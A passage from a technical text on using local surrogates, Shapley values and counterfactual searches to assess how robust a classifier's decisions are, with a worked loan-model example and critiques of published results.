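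*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) also changes the shape of the surrogate. It draws samples directly from a ball around the input and fits a spline, a model built from straight pieces that join at "knots". The paper compares this method with LIME and LEMON on five datasets, with three types of model and six kernel widths. LEMON uses the same sampling as the spline method but keeps a linear surrogate. On average, the spline's root-mean-square error was 32% lower than LEMON's and 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling alone accounts for a large part of the spline's gain over LIME.

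The spline did not always have the lowest error. On the breast cancer data with a neural network and the default kernel width, its error was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON. Both errors are large for a probability. The comparison covers only average error. A spline also has no single weight vector to put into the distance formula.

### Plausible samples

Many sampling schemes produce inputs that could not exist. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features in the UCI Adult census dataset and found that 73% of the samples broke a physical constraint. Nearly all of these had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Most people have zero for both, so noise makes each value negative half the time and at least one negative three quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. Redrawing records from the 150 nearest real people removed the violations.

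*Regional Explanations* (2026) lists sampling that ignores dependence between features among LIME's main weaknesses. In a breast cancer dataset, for example, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger perturbed the two independently, 66% of the samples were unusual compared with the real data, against 12% when he preserved the correlation. For a weakly correlated pair, both figures were about 7%.

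Whether implausible samples are a problem depends on the robustness claim. If the claim is about clerical errors or ordinary variation between applicants, a surrogate fitted to applicants who could not exist describes the model's behaviour on the wrong inputs. If the claim is about attackers, who can submit anything the interface accepts, the surrogate should cover strange inputs too, but not ones the interface would reject. In both cases, the assessor should write down the constraints on inputs before sampling and report the share of samples that break them.

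### New random seeds

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measures the effect of LIME's random sampling by running LIME R times on one image and averaging the rank correlation over all R(R − 1)/2 pairs of runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos average the cosine similarity between weight vectors instead.

High agreement does not imply a good fit, because a linear surrogate can miss the same pattern every time. On a California house price dataset, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that linear LIME had a stability of 0.999 but an R² of only 0.297. Their tree-based surrogate was slightly less stable, at 0.973, but had an R² of 0.960.

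A surrogate with good fidelity can also have unstable weights. In Burger's experiment with a random forest on the Adult data, drawing a second set of samples by the same procedure changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of 250 cases. Shuffling every feature column, which breaks the correlations between features, changed it in 20%. The squared error on held-out people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that cutting numerical features into bins changed LIME's attributions while its local R² stayed almost constant. To separate such effects from chance, the paper first measures how much the attributions change when only the random seed changes. An assessor comparing two models should also measure this variation first.

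To check a distance estimate, it is better to compute |g(x₀)| / ‖w‖_q for each seed and report the spread than to compare the weights by rank correlation or cosine similarity. If all the weights double between two runs while the surrogate's score at the input stays the same, both measures equal 1, but the estimated distance halves.

Variation across seeds can also reveal nonlinearity in the model. If the model is exactly linear in the sampled region, ordinary least squares recovers the same weights from any adequate set of samples, so if the weights differ between seeds, the model must bend or jump somewhere in the region. Matching weights are weaker evidence that the model is linear there. For the loan applicant, three runs of 100 samples each, drawn from the square of side 1, all miss the disc about 69% of the time. In those cases, all three runs return weights of exactly 2 and 1.

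### When a surrogate guarantees the label

Suppose the assessor knows that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ η at every point within distance R of x₀. As before, the label is the sign of f, and g(x) = w·x + b is linear. Take g(x₀) to be positive. Moving a distance r can lower g by at most r‖w‖_q, and f can be at most η below g, so

f(x) ≥ g(x) − η ≥ g(x₀) − r‖w‖_q − η.

The right-hand side is positive as long as r is less than (g(x₀) − η) / ‖w‖_q, and the label cannot change while f stays positive. The same argument works with the signs reversed. For |g(x₀)| > η, this gives

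ρ(x₀) ≥ min( R, (|g(x₀)| − η) / ‖w‖_q ).

The same reasoning gives an upper bound. Once g is more than η past zero, f must have changed sign too, so ρ(x₀) is at most (|g(x₀)| + η) / ‖w‖_q, provided this distance is less than R. For a surrogate with the loan model's weights and a largest error of 0.2, the L2 radius would lie between 0.80 and 0.98.

For the actual loan model, η is about 2.5 in any region that includes the whole disc, and |g(x₀)| is 2. The formula's numerator is therefore negative, so the surrogate gives no guarantee, even though it explains 98% of the variance. In a ball of radius 0.17, the surrogate with weights 2 and 1 is exact, so η = 0 and the formula's second term is 0.89. The guarantee is still capped at R = 0.17 because nobody has bounded the error outside the ball, and an assessor who forgets the cap will get the original overestimate of 0.89.

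Finding η is the hard part. The largest error among the samples is only a lower bound on it, since the error may be larger at a point between them. The average error doesn't help, because an error of any size won't change the average much if it is confined to a small enough region.

The surrogate's mean squared error gives an upper bound on the local failure rate. Across the square of side 1, the surrogate's score never falls below 0.5, so the model can decline an applicant only where its output differs from that score by at least 0.5. With a mean squared error of 0.0078, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of such points to 0.0078 / 0.5², or about 3.1%. The true rate is 0.13%. The bound is valid if the mean squared error is right, but the assessor could have counted the declines directly in the same set of queries.

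### No surrogate is best everywhere

Han and colleagues show that several explanation methods all choose the linear model g that minimises the average of a loss ℓ(f, g) over random changes to the input. The methods differ in the changes they use, which determine the neighbourhood, and in what g is fitted to match.

| Method | Changes to the input | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | added Gaussian noise | outputs |
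| SmoothGrad | added Gaussian noise | slopes |
| Plain gradient | added Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | scaling the whole input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | switching off random subsets of features, with more weight on small subsets | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switching off random subsets, with weights from the theory of Shapley values | outputs |
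| Occlusion | switching off one feature at a time | change in output |

Two methods can therefore disagree about a prediction and both be accurate, each over its own neighbourhood.

The methods that add noise suit robustness to small changes because, on a linear model, they recover the model's weights. Like LIME, the methods that scale or switch off features produce weights that also depend on the feature values. For a loan applicant at (0.1, 0.85), with "off" meaning zero, they give 0.2 and 0.85 instead of the model's weights of 2 and 1, which reverses the order of the two features.

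Their "no free lunch" theorem says that no explanation is accurate over every neighbourhood unless the model is itself as simple as the surrogate. Let G be the class of permitted surrogates, such as all linear models, and let

d(f, G) = min over g in G of the largest loss of g anywhere in the input space.

The theorem states that if a surrogate g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G), the worst error that even the best surrogate must make somewhere.

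To prove this, let x_adv be the input where g* has its largest loss over the whole space. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x₀ to x_adv, sampled evenly. The largest loss of g* on that line is its loss at x_adv. Since d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss over the whole space that any surrogate can have, this loss is at least d(f, G).

In the loan model, the score drops by about 2.5 at the edge of the disc. A linear surrogate cannot jump, so its error there is at least half the drop on one side or the other. With absolute error as the loss, d(f, G) is about 1.27. No sampling or fitting method can get a linear surrogate's error below that in a region that includes the disc.

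The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad point can be anywhere in the input space, perhaps far from any change the assessor cares about, and the proof does not use ε. So a surrogate may still be accurate throughout a particular ball, which is all the guarantee above requires. But the theorem does rule out calling an explanation accurate without specifying the neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy, then perturbed the features that each explanation method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, perturbing those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that scale or remove features did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. An assessor should therefore fit and test the surrogate on the same kind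 and size of change that the robustness claim covers.

### Searching for the region where an explanation holds

An assessor can fix an acceptable error and look for the largest region that meets it, instead of fixing a region and measuring the error. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) search for such a region using only queries to the model in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. They define fidelity at a point as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, choose a threshold θ, and seek the widest box centred on x₀ in which fidelity is at least θ everywhere.

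The search starts with a trial box and queries random points in it. If every point meets the threshold, the search tries a wider box, and otherwise a narrower one. After a success, it queries only the new outer layer. Each trial uses at most Q queries, and their experiments allow ten trials, so a search with Q = 1,000 costs at most 10,000 queries. They offer three ways to spend the budget on a trial:

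- Sample evenly over the region.
- Pick random centres and sample around each one, using more centres in each round.
- Do the same but keep dropping the half of the centres with the highest fidelity, so that the queries concentrate where a failure looks likely.

Suppose Q queries are drawn independently and uniformly at random from the region, and let F be the share of the region where fidelity is within ε of its true minimum. Each query misses that part with probability 1 − F, so all Q miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−QF). The lowest fidelity found is therefore within ε of the true minimum with probability at least 1 − exp(−QF).

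In the loan model, F is roughly the disc's share of the region. With 1,000 queries over the whole square of side 1, the probability of finding the disc is only about 72%. Growing the box in layers raises this probability considerably. The disc fills 0.67% of the layer between half-widths of 0.125 and 0.25, so 1,000 queries in that layer have a 99.9% probability of finding it.

The weakness is that F is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities of the sampled points. If every sample misses the disc, the estimate doesn't account for the disc, and the calculated probability is close to 1.

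Their synthetic test shows that this can happen. Near the origin, the model's score is the sum of its d inputs and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. With θ = 0.75, the correct half-width is 1/d, because the error is largest in the corners of the box. With ten features and 10,000 queries per trial, sampling around random centres returned an average half-width of 0.117 (standard error 0.008) instead of the correct 0.1. A box that wide has a minimum fidelity of about 0.71, yet the estimated probability of being within 0.01 of the true minimum was 1.000.

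With 10,000 features, the searches found half-widths between 0.000089 and 0.000094, close to the true value of 0.0001. They took between 5 and 113 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser took 73 minutes. But this accuracy probably does not come from detecting failures, because random inputs mostly cancel in a sum. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample drawn uniformly from a box ten times too wide has less than one chance in 10²¹ of revealing a failure.

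The match with 1/d more likely comes from the rule for shrinking a failed box, which caps the new width at the smallest of the failing point's coordinates that lie outside the last accepted box. The smallest of d numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/(d + 1), so a search that started from a half-width of 1 would land near 1/d by coincidence. Capping at the mean or largest coordinate instead gave boxes that were too wide in high dimensions, which is consistent with this explanation. A test whose correct answer is not 1/d would show whether the match is a coincidence.

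The method is useful for comparing explanations on real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied it to LIME and SHAP on two image datasets and two tabular ones, including HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications with 23 features. LIME's boxes were usually much wider. SHAP typically matched the model exactly at the input but became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own data, so LIME had no box, while SHAP had one. Explanations computed for other applicants inside a box shared 85% of their top five features with the original, compared with 77% for applicants outside. The difference is real but modest, and the criterion for "inside" was generous because only the top 60% of an applicant's features had to fall within the box.

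Even a correct box guarantees only that the explanation holds inside it, not that the label stays the same. Without the disc, the loan model is exactly linear, so a linear surrogate has perfect fidelity in a box of any width, but the applicant's label still changes at an L-infinity distance of 0.67. Conversely, the model with score 10 + sin(1000x₁) never changes its label, but no linear surrogate approximates it closely over more than a tiny region. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) provides separate certificates for the prediction and the explanation, since either can hold where the other fails.

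The bound derived earlier relates a box's fidelity to the radius that can be guaranteed. If f is a probability and the label changes at 0.5, a box with fidelity of at least θ has η = 1 − θ. With θ = 0.75, a surrogate that predicts the label "approve" gives a guarantee only if g(x₀) is greater than 0.75. The guaranteed L-infinity radius is then the smaller of the box's half-width and (g(x₀) − 0.75) / ‖w‖₁.

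Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that certifying robustness is the special case in which the explanation is a constant. When g equals f(x₀) everywhere, the search tests how far the score moves from f(x₀). For example, if f(x₀) is 0.9 and the search accepts a box at θ = 0.75, the score stays above 0.65 and the label holds throughout the box, provided that the queries did not miss a failure.

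## Using Shapley values to find the inputs a model is sensitive to

A local surrogate describes how a model's score changes around one input, whereas Shapley values divide the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. A feature with an attribution of zero may still be able to flip the label. This limits the use of Shapley values for assessing robustness, although many people read them as a list of what the model is sensitive to. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) also proved, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, that for flexible models there is no general rule for reliably inferring behaviour near an input from these numbers alone.

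### How SHAP computes an attribution

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee adapted it in 2017 under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), with the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. A team can play with someone missing, but most models need a value for every feature. SHAP therefore fills in the absent features with values from a background dataset, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes. For feature i of an input x with d features, the procedure is:

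1. Choose a subset S of the other features and fix them at their values in x.
2. Fill in everything else from a background row and query the model. Repeat for many rows and call the average output v(S).
3. Fix feature i as well and compute v(S ∪ {i}). The difference is the contribution of feature i, given S.
4. Average these differences over all subsets S:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

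The weights give the same result as adding the features in every possible order and averaging the change in v when feature i joins.

Take the loan model without its disc, s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, with past applicants again spread evenly from 0 to 2.1 on both features. For the applicant at (1, 1), the averages are:

| Features fixed at 1 | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 2.15 |
| x₁ | 2.05 |
| x₂ | 2.10 |
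| both | 2.00 |

The attribution for x₁ is ½(2.05 − 2.15) + ½(2.00 − 2.10) = −0.10, and for x₂ it is ½(2.10 − 2.15) + ½(2.00 − 2.05) = −0.05. Both are small and negative because the applicant is slightly below average on both features, but the slopes are still 2 and 1.

With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, so most software samples them. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of subsets. Two runs on the same input can therefore use different subsets and different background rows.

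The procedure above is the "interventional" version of SHAP, which ignores any correlation between the fixed features and the filled-in ones. The "conditional" version fills in values that are typical of people who share the fixed values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging a model and the conditional one for measuring how informative a feature is in the observed data, and asks researchers to name the version they used. The interventional version is the right one for robustness because it always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the conditional version can give such a feature a nonzero value. However, many interventional queries combine feature values that never occur together.

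### Completeness and linearity

Two properties of SHAP matter for what follows.

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output at x minus its average output over the background. For the loan applicant, −0.10 − 0.05 = 2.00 − 2.15.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own background values.

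Together they determine the attribution in any such model. If feature i contributes fᵢ(xᵢ) to the output, then

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the background.

Integrated gradients also has both properties, with a single baseline input in place of the background data.

For a linear model with weights βᵢ, the formula becomes φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ), so an assessor who knows that the model is linear can recover its weights exactly. The applicant is 0.05 below the mean on both features, so dividing the attributions, −0.10 and −0.05, by −0.05 gives weights of 2 and 1, which the assessor can use directly in the distance formula. The recovery fails only when a feature equals its mean, because its attribution is then zero whatever its weight.

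### A zero attribution does not mean insensitivity

Suppose a model takes one feature x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and outputs the score f(x) = 3x² − 1. The average score is zero, so the SHAP value at any x is f(x).

| x | SHAP value | Change in score if x rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.577 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 0 | −1 | +0.03 |
| 0.577 | 0 | +0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | +0.57 |

The attribution is zero at both x = 0.577 and x = −0.577, but a small increase in x raises the score by 0.38 at the first point and lowers it at the second. At x = 0 the attribution is −1, although the score hardly responds to the same increase. If the label is the sign of the score, the decision boundary is at x = ±0.577, so the attribution is zero where the predicted label is easiest to change.

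*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of insensitivity. A model can ignore a feature everywhere, ignore it throughout some neighbourhood of x, or have zero slope at x. A claim about robustness requires the second kind. SHAP guarantees a value of zero only for features that the model ignores everywhere, and a feature with a value of zero may still matter. A nonzero value shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, though possibly far from x.

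The same problem remains when SHAP values are averaged over a dataset. The usual summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is about 0.77 for 3x² − 1, even though the best-fitting straight line is flat. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a quadratic of this kind to prove that a feature can rank first in importance yet have no overall direction.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, ask whether a small average SHAP value justifies dropping a feature. For robustness it does not, because the model can still be sensitive to that feature. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, both 1 or both −1 equally often, and the score is x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1. In every row, x₁ contributes −1 when x₂ is absent and +1 when it is present, so the SHAP value of x₁ is zero throughout the dataset.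 But when both features are 1, changing x₁ alone to −1 lowers the score from 1 to −1 and flips the label.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such failures affect every complete and linear method. They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The assessor has a yes-or-no question about the model near x, sees the attribution and answers with some rule, which may involve chance. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, write out three of these questions as formulas:

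- Can moving feature i by at most δ change the output by more than a given amount?
- Is the average output higher just above the current value of feature i than just below it? (This matters for "recourse", the steps someone could take to get a better decision.)
- Does feature i have any effect at all within the neighbourhood?

The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "yes" among all the models for which "yes" is correct. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "no" among all the models for which "no" is correct. A rule that ignores the model and answers "yes" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution has a higher total.

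It requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with many different behaviours elsewhere, and background data that includes values outside the neighbourhood of x. Piecewise linear functions are rich enough, and ordinary neural networks can represent them.

The proof uses the fact that a model's behaviour near x does not constrain its behaviour elsewhere. In a model that adds up one function per feature, the attribution of feature i is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ. The behaviour of fᵢ near xᵢ determines only a small part of that average, and the rest can be anything.

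For example, if the feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the interval from 0.477 to 0.677 holds 10% of the background. One model is flat at 1 across this interval. Another follows 1 + 10(x − 0.577) there, so it is steep but also averages 1. If either model averages 1 outside the interval, its attribution at 0.577 is 0. If it averages −2.33 outside, its overall average is −2 and its attribution is 3. So a flat model and a steep model can have the same attribution, whether that is 0, 3 or any other number.

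Any rule based only on attributions returns "yes" with the same probability p for two models with the same attributions. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

The problem remains even when the model's outputs are bounded. Suppose they are probabilities and both models return 0.5 at x. Each model's average outside the interval can still be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so its attribution can be anything between about −0.45 and 0.45. The problem also occurs in smooth models such as 3x² − 1, whose slope never exceeds 6 in size on its range. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses a different, logical definition of relevance, also constructs a Lipschitz continuous regression model for which SHAP gives misleading attributions. Lipschitz continuity means that the model's output never changes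 by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so SHAP may still be informative about some networks, including the one under assessment. On a nearly linear model, large attributions may track the sensitive features quite well. But an assessor who knows only that the model is a neural network can't tell from the attributions whether this is such a case. Knowing more about the model helps, and Günther and colleagues study how simple a model must be for its explanations to be informative. Extra queries also help, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many are needed to directly answer questions like whether the model is sensitive to a feature.

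### How attributions perform on trained networks

Nobody trains a network to make SHAP fail in the way the proof requires, so SHAP might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on tabular data and images, then checking how well attributions predicted the networks' local behaviour.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance.

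These results are good evidence that the theorem matters for more than contrived functions. The failure of gradients on images needs another explanation, though, because a gradient correctly describes a small enough neighbourhood. The slopes of these networks may change over shorter distances than the questions covered.

Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*. They trained models on data from a random quadratic function and a simulated electric arc furnace, then compared each explanation with the true slopes, which they could calculate. SHAP and LIME failed to recover the true slopes even when the training data had no noise, and methods based on slopes did better.

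However, the scoring was unfair to SHAP. It multiplied every method's output by the feature's value, then compared the result with the slope times that value. For a linear model whose features average zero, the SHAP value is already the slope times the feature's value, so multiplying it again causes a correct SHAP value to be scored as wrong. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their metric favours methods based on slopes.

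*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids this problem by altering 116 internal features of a language model and comparing the effects with the features' SHAP values. Larger SHAP values went with larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28. The sign of a SHAP value was not significantly related to the direction of the effect. The weights of a linear classifier trained on the same features predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. This fits the distinction between a contribution and a slope, because the sign of a SHAP value also depends on whether the feature is above or below its average.

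Confusing a feature's attribution score with the model's sensitivity to that feature can hurt loan applicants. Many lenders explain a refusal by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) found that these lists can contain features that would not help the applicant if they changed. They propose ranking features by the probability that changing each one produces the desired decision. For a declined applicant, this probability is a local failure rate in which only one feature varies, and it is calculated from the model's actual responses.

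### Replies to the theorem

Enouen and Liu argue that critics have asked SHAP the wrong question. In their view a SHAP value is the height of a curve at one point, and nobody should expect a single height to reveal a slope. Their example is cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), where the attribution of x₁ is zero at x₁ = ¼ although the function clearly depends on x₁. (The slope there is −2π, the steepest the cosine gets.)

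They recommend computing SHAP values repeatedly while varying one feature at a time. If the model has no interactions between features, the resulting curves determine the model up to a constant, which is enough to answer all three questions above. To check for interactions, they suggest training a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one-feature curves, and seeing whether it can match the black box.

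This is a fair account of what SHAP measures, but it offers little to someone who can query the model. If the model has no interactions between features, varying one feature and querying the model directly traces the same curve, shifted by a constant, with one query per point instead of hundreds or thousands. The GAM check would also miss the loan model's disc, because it measures average fit and an additive model can explain 99.9% of the variance over the past applicants.

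Selbæk and Hammer provide the best recent evidence in SHAP's favour. To turn attributions into a predictor, they plotted each feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values, averaged them within 20 bins and added up the resulting curves. They did the same for LIME, and compared both with two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots (PDP) show the average prediction with one feature held at each value, while accumulated local effects (ALE) add up small changes within narrow intervals. The scores below are R² against the model's own predictions on held-out data, averaged over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model:

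| Source of the curves | Curves added as they are | Curves rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Model's own predictions, averaged in bins | – | 0.781 |

SHAP ranks first, so its values contain information about how a model uses its features. Much of its lead over the other methods disappears once each curve can be rescaled. SHAP beats the control in the last row, which uses no explanation, by only 0.042. On synthetic data with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence in all five designs.

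The scores also measure how well the curves fit across a whole dataset. Each curve combines the attributions of many inputs, which supports Enouen and Liu's advice to look at curves instead of single values. But a curve gives little information about whether one applicant's label would stay the same after a small change.

Replacing the global background with inputs close to x stops distant behaviour from affecting the attributions, but ordinary SHAP then fails to show how sensitive the model is. If the background is centred on x, xᵢ − meanᵢ is zero for every feature, so a linear model gets attributions of zero however steep it is.

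*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) solves this by attributing the variance of the model's output instead of the output itself. The method adds Gaussian noise to x and measures how much the output's variance falls when each feature is held fixed. In a linear model, a feature with coefficient βᵢ gets an attribution of −βᵢ² times the variance of the noise, which reflects the size of the slope but not its sign. For the function 3x² − 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the attribution is about −0.12 at x = 0.577, where SHAP gives zero, and −0.002 at x = 0, where the function is flat. Gajewski and colleagues report that the method outperformed KernelSHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

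VARSHAP is also useful for robustness because its attributions add up to minus the total variance of the score under noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the local failure rate is at most this variance divided by the square of the average score. For the loan applicant with the same noise, the variance is about 0.061 and the bound is about 1.5%, while the true rate is 0.27%. If the samples miss the disc, the estimated variance and bound are too low, as a surrogate's error would be.

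In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) also keep Shapley values but change the quantity that is divided among the inputs. They propose a new definition of SHAP scores to avoid the misleading rankings that they and others had found.

### Using SHAP to choose what to test

SHAP can still help an assessor decide which features to query first in a robustness assessment. If a feature's SHAP values vary widely across many inputs, the model uses that feature for at least some of them, and the assessor can vary it around the input of interest and check whether the label changes. Features with small values on every input can be tested later, but they should still get at least a few queries, since the example with two equal features shows that the model may still be sensitive to them.

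The queries SHAP makes to compute its attributions can be more useful than the attributions themselves. With the disc restored, the loan applicant's exact SHAP values change from −0.10 and −0.05 to about −0.076 and −0.073. Nobody could infer a defect from these values. Treating the model as linear would give both features a weight of roughly 1.5, which is wrong for both, and would put the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.95.

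But some of SHAP's queries keep x₂ at 1 and take x₁ from a past applicant. About 1.9% of these land in the disc and return "decline". With 100 background rows, there is an 85% chance that at least one does, which would prove that the robustness radius is at most 0.22. SHAP's averaging hides these individual results, so the assessor should save the label of every query. These queries can reach the disc because it lies directly along the x₁ axis from the applicant. If its centre were at (1.15, 1.15), no query that fixes just one of the applicant's features could reach it, and the assessor would need a search designed to find it.

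## Measuring distance to the decision boundary with counterfactual explanations

A linear surrogate misses the loan model's disc, and Shapley values average out its effect. A counterfactual search is more likely to find the disc because it looks directly for the nearest input with a different label. One query to the model is enough to confirm that the input found has a different label.

### Every counterfactual gives an upper bound

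For an input x, the search tries to solve

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

The robustness radius ρ(x) is the distance from an input x to its nearest counterfactual, so the distance to any counterfactual is an upper bound on ρ(x). The bound is exact only if no closer counterfactual exists, which the search for counterfactuals cannot establish on its own.

Suppose the search for the loan applicant at (1, 1) first tries (0, 0), which the model declines. This gives an L2 bound of 1.41. The assessor can tighten the bound using labels alone, by querying the midpoint between the two points, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Ten queries locate the change to within a thousandth of the original distance, and the bound falls to 0.94. A search that also varies the direction reaches the nearest point on the linear boundary, (0.2, 0.6), and gives a bound of 0.89. A search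 that finds a point in the disc and then moves to the disc's nearest edge gives 0.18. All four distances are valid upper bounds on the radius, which is 0.18.

### CERTIFAI and its robustness score

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, turned this idea into a robustness score for black-box models. They search with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeatedly keeping the best and altering them:

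1. Generate random inputs and keep those that the model labels differently from x.
2. Give each candidate a fitness of 1/d(x, c) and select the fittest.
3. Change some feature values at random in a share of the candidates, and swap feature values between others.
4. Query the model on the results and discard any that have the original label.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the closest candidate.

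The search needs only labels, so it works on any kind of classifier, but it can take many queries. For the MNIST digits, Sharma and colleagues evolved 30,000 candidates over 1,000 generations, which could take 30 million queries per image. The counterfactual images looked almost identical to the originals.

CERScore measures a model's robustness as the average distance from an input to the counterfactual found for it. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model. For tabular data, the distance combines the L1 distance over numerical features with the share of categorical features that differ. For images, it is 1/SSIM, where SSIM (the structural similarity index) measures how alike two images look to people and equals 1 for identical images. An unchanged image therefore has a distance of 1, so only the part of an image score above 1 is informative.

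To test the score, they took 50 ImageNet images from each of 100 classes and searched for a counterfactual in each network's second most likely class. (An interface that returns only the top label would not reveal this class.) They compared the results with CLEVER, which uses the model's gradients.

| Network | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
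| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

The two scores rank the three networks in the same order. This is encouraging, but unrelated scores would agree by chance one time in six, and the intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap.

The interval for Inception-v3 is also strangely wide. If Sharma and colleagues calculated it in the usual way from all 5,000 images, the distances had a standard deviation of about 2.9, even though their mean was 1.17 and none could be below 1. A standard deviation that large requires at least one counterfactual with a distance above 40, which means an SSIM below 0.025. An image that different from the original probably comes from a failed search rather than a very robust prediction. About a dozen such images would account for Inception-v3's entire lead over ResNet-50. The median distance would have been a safer summary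 than the mean.

Sharma and colleagues also compared three kinds of model on small tabular datasets: a decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary, and a neural network. They divided each score by the average distance between two data points of the same class to make scores comparable across datasets. Test accuracy is in brackets.

| Dataset | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
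|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.486 (98.61%) |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.124 (96.50%) |
| Iris flowers | 0.132 (95.67%) | 0.235 (95.67%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

The decision tree comes last on every dataset. All three models are equally accurate on the iris data, so the score measures something that accuracy does not. The differences between the SVM and the network on the last two datasets are too small to mean much without error bars. The network's 98.61% accuracy on the diabetes data is suspiciously high compared with that of the other two models, and test rows may have leaked into its training data.

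### How a weak search makes a model look robust

Suppose the genetic search on the loan model starts from candidates spread evenly between 0 and 2.1 on both features. The disc makes up 0.5% of the area that the model declines. CERTIFAI's standard population size is the square of the number of features, which is four here. The chance that at least one of the four candidates starts in the disc is 2%. With 500 candidates, the number Sharma and colleagues used to explain predictions on the diabetes data, the chance is 92%. Later mutations can also land in the disc, but this is unlikely.

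The same model can score 0.18 or 0.89 depending on the size of the search. An assessor who accepted the first random counterfactual would report about 1.1. The error always makes the model look more robust than it is, since no search can return a distance below the true radius. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because a search may work better on one model than on another. A decision tree's boundary consists of thresholds on single features, which may suit a search that changes a few feature values at a time. This could explain part of the tree's low score in the table above.

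A larger budget does not remove the problem entirely. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, note that computing the exact minimum distance is intractable for modern neural networks, so in practice every search returns an upper bound that may be far from the true minimum. The assessor can still test the search by doubling the population and the number of generations. If the average distance falls, the first search was too weak, but even if it doesn't, the search may have missed a closer counterfactual.

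It also helps to report the share of inputs whose counterfactual lies at least r away, for several values of r. This share is an upper bound on the share of inputs with a robustness radius of at least r. A few failed searches barely change it but can dominate the mean distance.

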